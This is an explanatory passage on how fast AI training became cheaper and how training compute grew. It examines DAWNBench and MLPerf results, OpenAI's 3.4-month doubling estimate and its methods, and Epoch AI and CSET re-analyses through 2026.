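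Howard's account explains much of the first step. His team began training on images 128 pixels wide, instead of the usual 224, and moved to larger ones later. A network can learn roughly what a dog looks like from small images and needs larger ones mainly to tell breeds apart. The team also used half-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 bits rather than 32 and ran especially fast on the V100.

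MLPerf's stricter rules limit such inventions, but engineers still found ways to speed up training. NVIDIA's software improvements made each epoch 1.24 times as fast in seven months. Google's engineers cut the time to reach the target from 76.9 seconds to 67.1 by changing how the training procedure adjusts the network, but they could not enter that time because the closed division did not allow the change.

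The effect of better chips is harder to isolate. In December 2017, an entrant with eight P100 GPUs, a newer type than the K80, trained a 152-layer ResNet in under two days, 5.5 times as fast as the 10-day run on eight K80s. The new chips probably account for much of the difference, but the entrant also used different software.

Training cost fell more because of faster training than because of lower hourly prices. Google's March 2018 entry on a single Cloud TPU took 12 hours 27 minutes and cost $82.07. Its September entry took 2 hours 45 minutes and cost $12.60, a 6.5-fold fall in cost. Training became 4.5 times as fast, while the hourly price fell by 30%, from about $6.59 to $4.60.

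### Reading comprehension

DAWNBench also timed how long systems took to train to an F1 score of 75 on SQuAD. The AI Index reported that this time had fallen from over seven hours in October 2017 to less than 19 minutes in March 2019. Both times match the leaderboard, and the speedup is about 24-fold. Each run used a single GPU, so none of the speedup came from adding chips. However, the target was 20 points below the best score of 2019, so the figures do not measure how long it took to train a leading system.

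The chapter's other two SQuAD figures start from runs that were not the best of their time. The chapter reports that training cost fell from $8 to 57 cents. Stanford DAWN had listed runs at $5.78, $6.87 and $8.44 in October 2017, and from the cheapest of these the fall is 10-fold rather than about 14-fold. The chapter also reports that the time to answer one question fell from 638 milliseconds to 7, a gain of more than 80-fold. But another system already took only 100 milliseconds in October 2017, which makes the gain about 13-fold.

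### After 2019

Stanford DAWN stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020 to focus on MLPerf. That month, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba set the last records for both speed and cost. Its cheapest run took about 22 minutes on one machine and cost $7.43. With 16 machines, the team trained the network in 2 minutes 38 seconds for only $14.42. Until then, there had been no cost figure for a run at record speed.

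The 2021 AI Index took its training times from MLPerf alone instead of mixing two benchmarks. It still used DAWNBench for cost, and reported a fall of about 150-fold, from around $1,100 in 2017 to $7.43. The starting figure was the lower of the two October 2017 prices. The 2019 edition had used the higher one, $2,323, which would have made the fall 313-fold. A later edition put the 2021 cost at $4.60.

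These figures measure the cost of repeating an old result. The cost of training the largest new models rose, because developers used much bigger networks and far more data. Stanford HAI estimated in the 2025 AI Index that Meta had spent about $170 million training its language model Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 23 million times the price of Alibaba's cheapest run.

By 2026 MLPerf also timed the training of language models of this size. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Microsoft reached the benchmark's target for Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. That is about 965 GPU-hours, which would have cost less than $10,000 even at $10 per GPU-hour, so such a record covers only a tiny part of the work of fully training the model.

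## Was training compute doubling every 3.4 months?

The computing power used to train a selection of large, well-known AI systems did double about every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2017. Growth slowed around 2018, and the newest estimate of the doubling time is 5.2 months. The 3.4-month figure covers only the amount of computing, not how well the systems performed. Most of the rise in computing power came from using more chips and spending more money.

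### Where the figure came from

OpenAI published its analysis in May 2018. The original text, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law. A note to the chart gave the best fit as 3.43 months, so OpenAI's later change to 3.4 only corrected the rounding. OpenAI also changed the doubling time for Moore's law to two years. Over the years it analyzed, computing would have grown 12-fold at the 18-month rate and 7-fold at the two-year rate, compared with an estimated rise of more than 300,000-fold.

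In 2019 OpenAI added older results, beginning with the perceptron, a simple neural network, in 1959. It divided the history into two eras, with training compute doubling about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterward. The AI Index reprinted both charts but strengthened the wording. OpenAI had written that results before 2012 "roughly" tracked Moore's law, and that it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone. The AI Index wrote that "AI results closely tracked Moore's Law" and called the change in 2012 a structural break.

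The older data cannot support the word "closely". The chart labels only 11 results from before AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues' entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest. OpenAI aimed to get these older estimates right only to within a factor of ten, because many papers left out details of the computers. If the first and last estimates were each off by that much in opposite directions, the true doubling time could be as short as about 19 months or as long as about 32.

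### Two ways to estimate training compute

OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Like a kilowatt-hour, it measures a total amount, so a slow computer can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

When a paper described a network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. For each image, AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion steps that combine a multiplication and an addition, and each step counts as two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so the total is three times as large. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

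1.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 90 × 0.75 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

This comes to 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gave 0.0054, probably because it rounded the inputs only for publication.

The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed that they did useful work at a third of their peak speed:

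2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI published both estimates for five of the systems.

| System | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq, for translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG, for images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2, for speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is about 40%, well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI said it was aiming for. In most cases OpenAI also checked its numbers with the researchers. At least one estimate was much rougher. For Neural Machine Translation, OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by about 32 to allow for the larger production version, but it reasoned that the right factor could have been anywhere from 10 to 100.

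### Checking the doubling time

The headline figures of a 300,000-fold rise and a 3.4-month doubling time are consistent. The rise is log<sub>2</sub>(300,000) ≈ 18.2 doublings, which take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet dates from September 2012, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, 61 months later.

Over so many doublings, estimation errors have little effect on the doubling time, and less than the choice of systems does. If OpenAI underestimated AlexNet's training compute by a factor of three and overestimated AlphaGo Zero's by the same factor, the true increase would be about 33,000-fold and the doubling time 4.1 months. If both errors were reversed, the doubling time would be 2.9 months.

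OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of computing for their time and had enough published detail to estimate their computing. Its chart labels 15 of them from 2012 on. The chapter's phrase "the largest AI training runs" describes this group only loosely, since one member, the Atari-playing program DQN, used about 1/200 as much computing as AlexNet. OpenAI also listed some important results that had needed little computing, but left them out of the trend. One was the Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its training in 2017 took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's.

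The totals also sometimes cover different kinds of work. For Neural Architecture Search, a method that tries out many network designs, OpenAI added up the compute used to train 12,800 networks. Epoch AI notes that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

### More chips, more money

According to OpenAI, better chips explain part of the growth, but it came mainly from researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, each performing 1 to 2 trillion operations per second. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, each performing 5 to 10 trillion. Each chip was about five times as fast, while the number of chips grew more than tenfold.

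Moore's law describes the progress of individual chips, while training compute also depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. Much of the gap between the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and the 3.4-month doubling time of training compute therefore reflects larger budgets.

The chapter's phrase "AI results closely tracked Moore's Law" makes it easy to mistake growth in compute for growth in ability. One online textbook originally stated that AI capabilities were doubling about every 3.4 months, and credited OpenAI and others with the finding. The forum post *On AI and Compute* reports the figure correctly, but its author's first reaction was that powerful AI must be closer than people thought. That conclusion also requires an estimate of how much ability each doubling of compute adds.

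On ImageNet, error rates fell much more slowly than computing grew. If errors had halved every time computing doubled, 18 doublings would have cut AlexNet's 40% top-1 error rate to about 0.0002%. The best error rate was still about 10% in 2021. OpenAI argued that more computing seems to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, but it never claimed that performance doubles at the same rate.

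### Epoch AI's re-analysis

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems. In 2022 its researchers used the same estimation methods as OpenAI on a larger set of systems, starting with the period OpenAI had covered.

| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sept. 2012 to Dec. 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| Without the largest | Sept. 2012 to Dec. 2017 | 24 | 4.5 months |
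| Largest only | Sept. 2015 to Dec. 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months |
| All | Dec. 2017 to Feb. 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months |
| Largest only | Dec. 2017 to Feb. 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months |
| All | Sept. 2012 to Feb. 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |

The first row supports OpenAI. Its uncertainty range runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so 3.7 and 3.4 are not meaningfully different.

Growth over the whole period was slower than in either part because there is a drop between the two fitted lines. The line for the first period ends at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the line for the second starts at about a twentieth of that. A few very large systems, especially DeepMind's Go programs, had pulled up the end of the first line.

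Epoch AI considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017 or a separate group of very large systems had appeared in late 2015, when some developers began to spend far more than others. It preferred the second explanation, under which OpenAI's line was steep partly because it started with ordinary systems and ended with exceptionally large ones.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the work with three times as much data and found that training compute for notable systems had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months. Compute for systems that ranked among the ten largest at their release had grown faster, by 5.3-fold a year, but this growth had slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018.

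To estimate the slowdown, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master because these two alone distort the trend. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward, at 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI suggested that developers at first used much less computing than they could easily get, and that growth slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. It was not confident in this explanation.

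Later systems provide another test. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020. If compute had grown fourfold a year from there, it would have reached about 10<sup>25</sup> by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Doubling every 3.4 months would have led to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 15 times Epoch AI's estimate.

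### How long the trend could last

OpenAI saw reasons for the trend to continue for several more years, such as new AI chips and strong commercial incentives, but it warned that one could not tell from past trends how long this one would last. It thought absolute limits were "far away" because the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost several million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at this rate of growth, the hardware cost of the largest run would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in only five years, or 17.6 doublings, if chip prices and the length of training runs stayed the same.

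CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated in early 2022 that if the trend continued and the price of computing stayed the same, a single leading model would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Falling prices would hardly delay this, because each halving of the price offsets only one doubling of compute, or 3.4 months of the trend. If the amount of computing per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

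CSET found a similar limit in the supply of chips. It estimated that data centers received about 35 million accelerators a year. By December 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every accelerator in the world's cloud data centers for three years. CSET said its chip count was rough, but even a tenfold error would have moved the date by only a year.

The largest models also no longer fit on one chip, and splitting them across many increased the time spent exchanging results between chips. CSET saw signs that the trend had already weakened. GPT-3 had fallen below the trend line, and a planned trillion-parameter model, which would have needed 42,000 petaflop/s-days to train, would have been a year behind the trend if released in October 2021.

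CSET correctly expected growth to slow rather than stop suddenly. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from October 2017 to October 2026, it would have doubled 31.8 times, a 3.6-billion-fold rise from AlphaGo Zero's roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to about 5 × 10<sup>32</sup>.

The largest known training runs are far smaller than the old trend implies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10<sup>27</sup> operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the trend overshoots by a factor of more than 500,000. Epoch AI estimates, in separate analyses, that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost $490 million to train. At the same price per operation, a run on the old trend line would cost more than $500 trillion. The Grok 4 estimates depend on vague public statements by xAI, but even a tenfold error would make little difference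 to this comparison.

### Doing more with the same computing

Counting operations also misses improvements in method. For *AI and Efficiency* (2020), OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown trained newer networks on ImageNet, mostly from open-source code, and recorded how much computing each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

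In other areas, the training compute needed fell faster. A Transformer translated from English to French better than Seq2Seq had three years earlier, with 61 times less compute. One year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level at Go with eight times less. OpenAI cautioned that it had data on only a few tasks, all in areas that had attracted heavy investment.

OpenAI and CSET drew different conclusions from such figures. OpenAI compared the 44-fold saving from better methods with an 11-fold saving from Moore's law over the same years, and concluded that methods had contributed more than hardware. CSET compared a 25-fold saving by 2018 with the 300,000-fold rise in training compute, and concluded that increased compute had contributed more than better methods. OpenAI's comparison is more even, because both of its numbers measure the falling cost of a fixed task. CSET's 300,000-fold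 figure measures how much more compute developers chose to use on new and harder tasks. The savings from methods and hardware multiply, so together they would have made AlexNet's result about 480 times cheaper.

These savings weaken the link between a model's training compute and its ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked the improved methods that other companies used.

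### Growth rates in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The 5.2-month doubling time comes from this estimate. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold growth a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6 to 4.6 months.

Higher spending is still the main cause of the growth in training compute. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these rates give about 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured figure.

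The AI Index now uses Epoch AI's data. Its 2025 edition gave a doubling time of about five months for the training compute of notable models, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that training compute is still rising. It also reports that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that rate does not apply to single training runs.

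If single training runs grow fivefold a year and total capacity grows only 3.3-fold, each leading run uses a growing share of the world's AI chips. This cannot continue forever, but the limit is much further off than it was on the old trend. Grok 4 used about 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, or roughly 0.2% of what the world's AI chips could deliver in a year at the end of 2025. At current rates, that share would reach 100% in about 15 years.

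Some series still show growth close to the old rate. In the New York Times figures that Parekh cites, training compute for OpenAI's GPT models rose about 50-million-fold from 2018 to 2026, a doubling time of just under four months. But GPT-1 used only about 1/8,000 of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, so much of this growth was catching up with the largest systems. Epoch AI found the same pattern among language models generally. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, with slower growth after they caught up with the largest systems around 2020.

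Anthropic has said that its leading models mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to a reply to that post, the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more.

Such disclosures are rare, and estimates have become harder to check since 2018. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training time of several of their most demanding models. When Epoch AI cannot estimate a model's training compute by counting operations or from the hardware used, it sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates are not independent evidence that more compute leads to higher scores.
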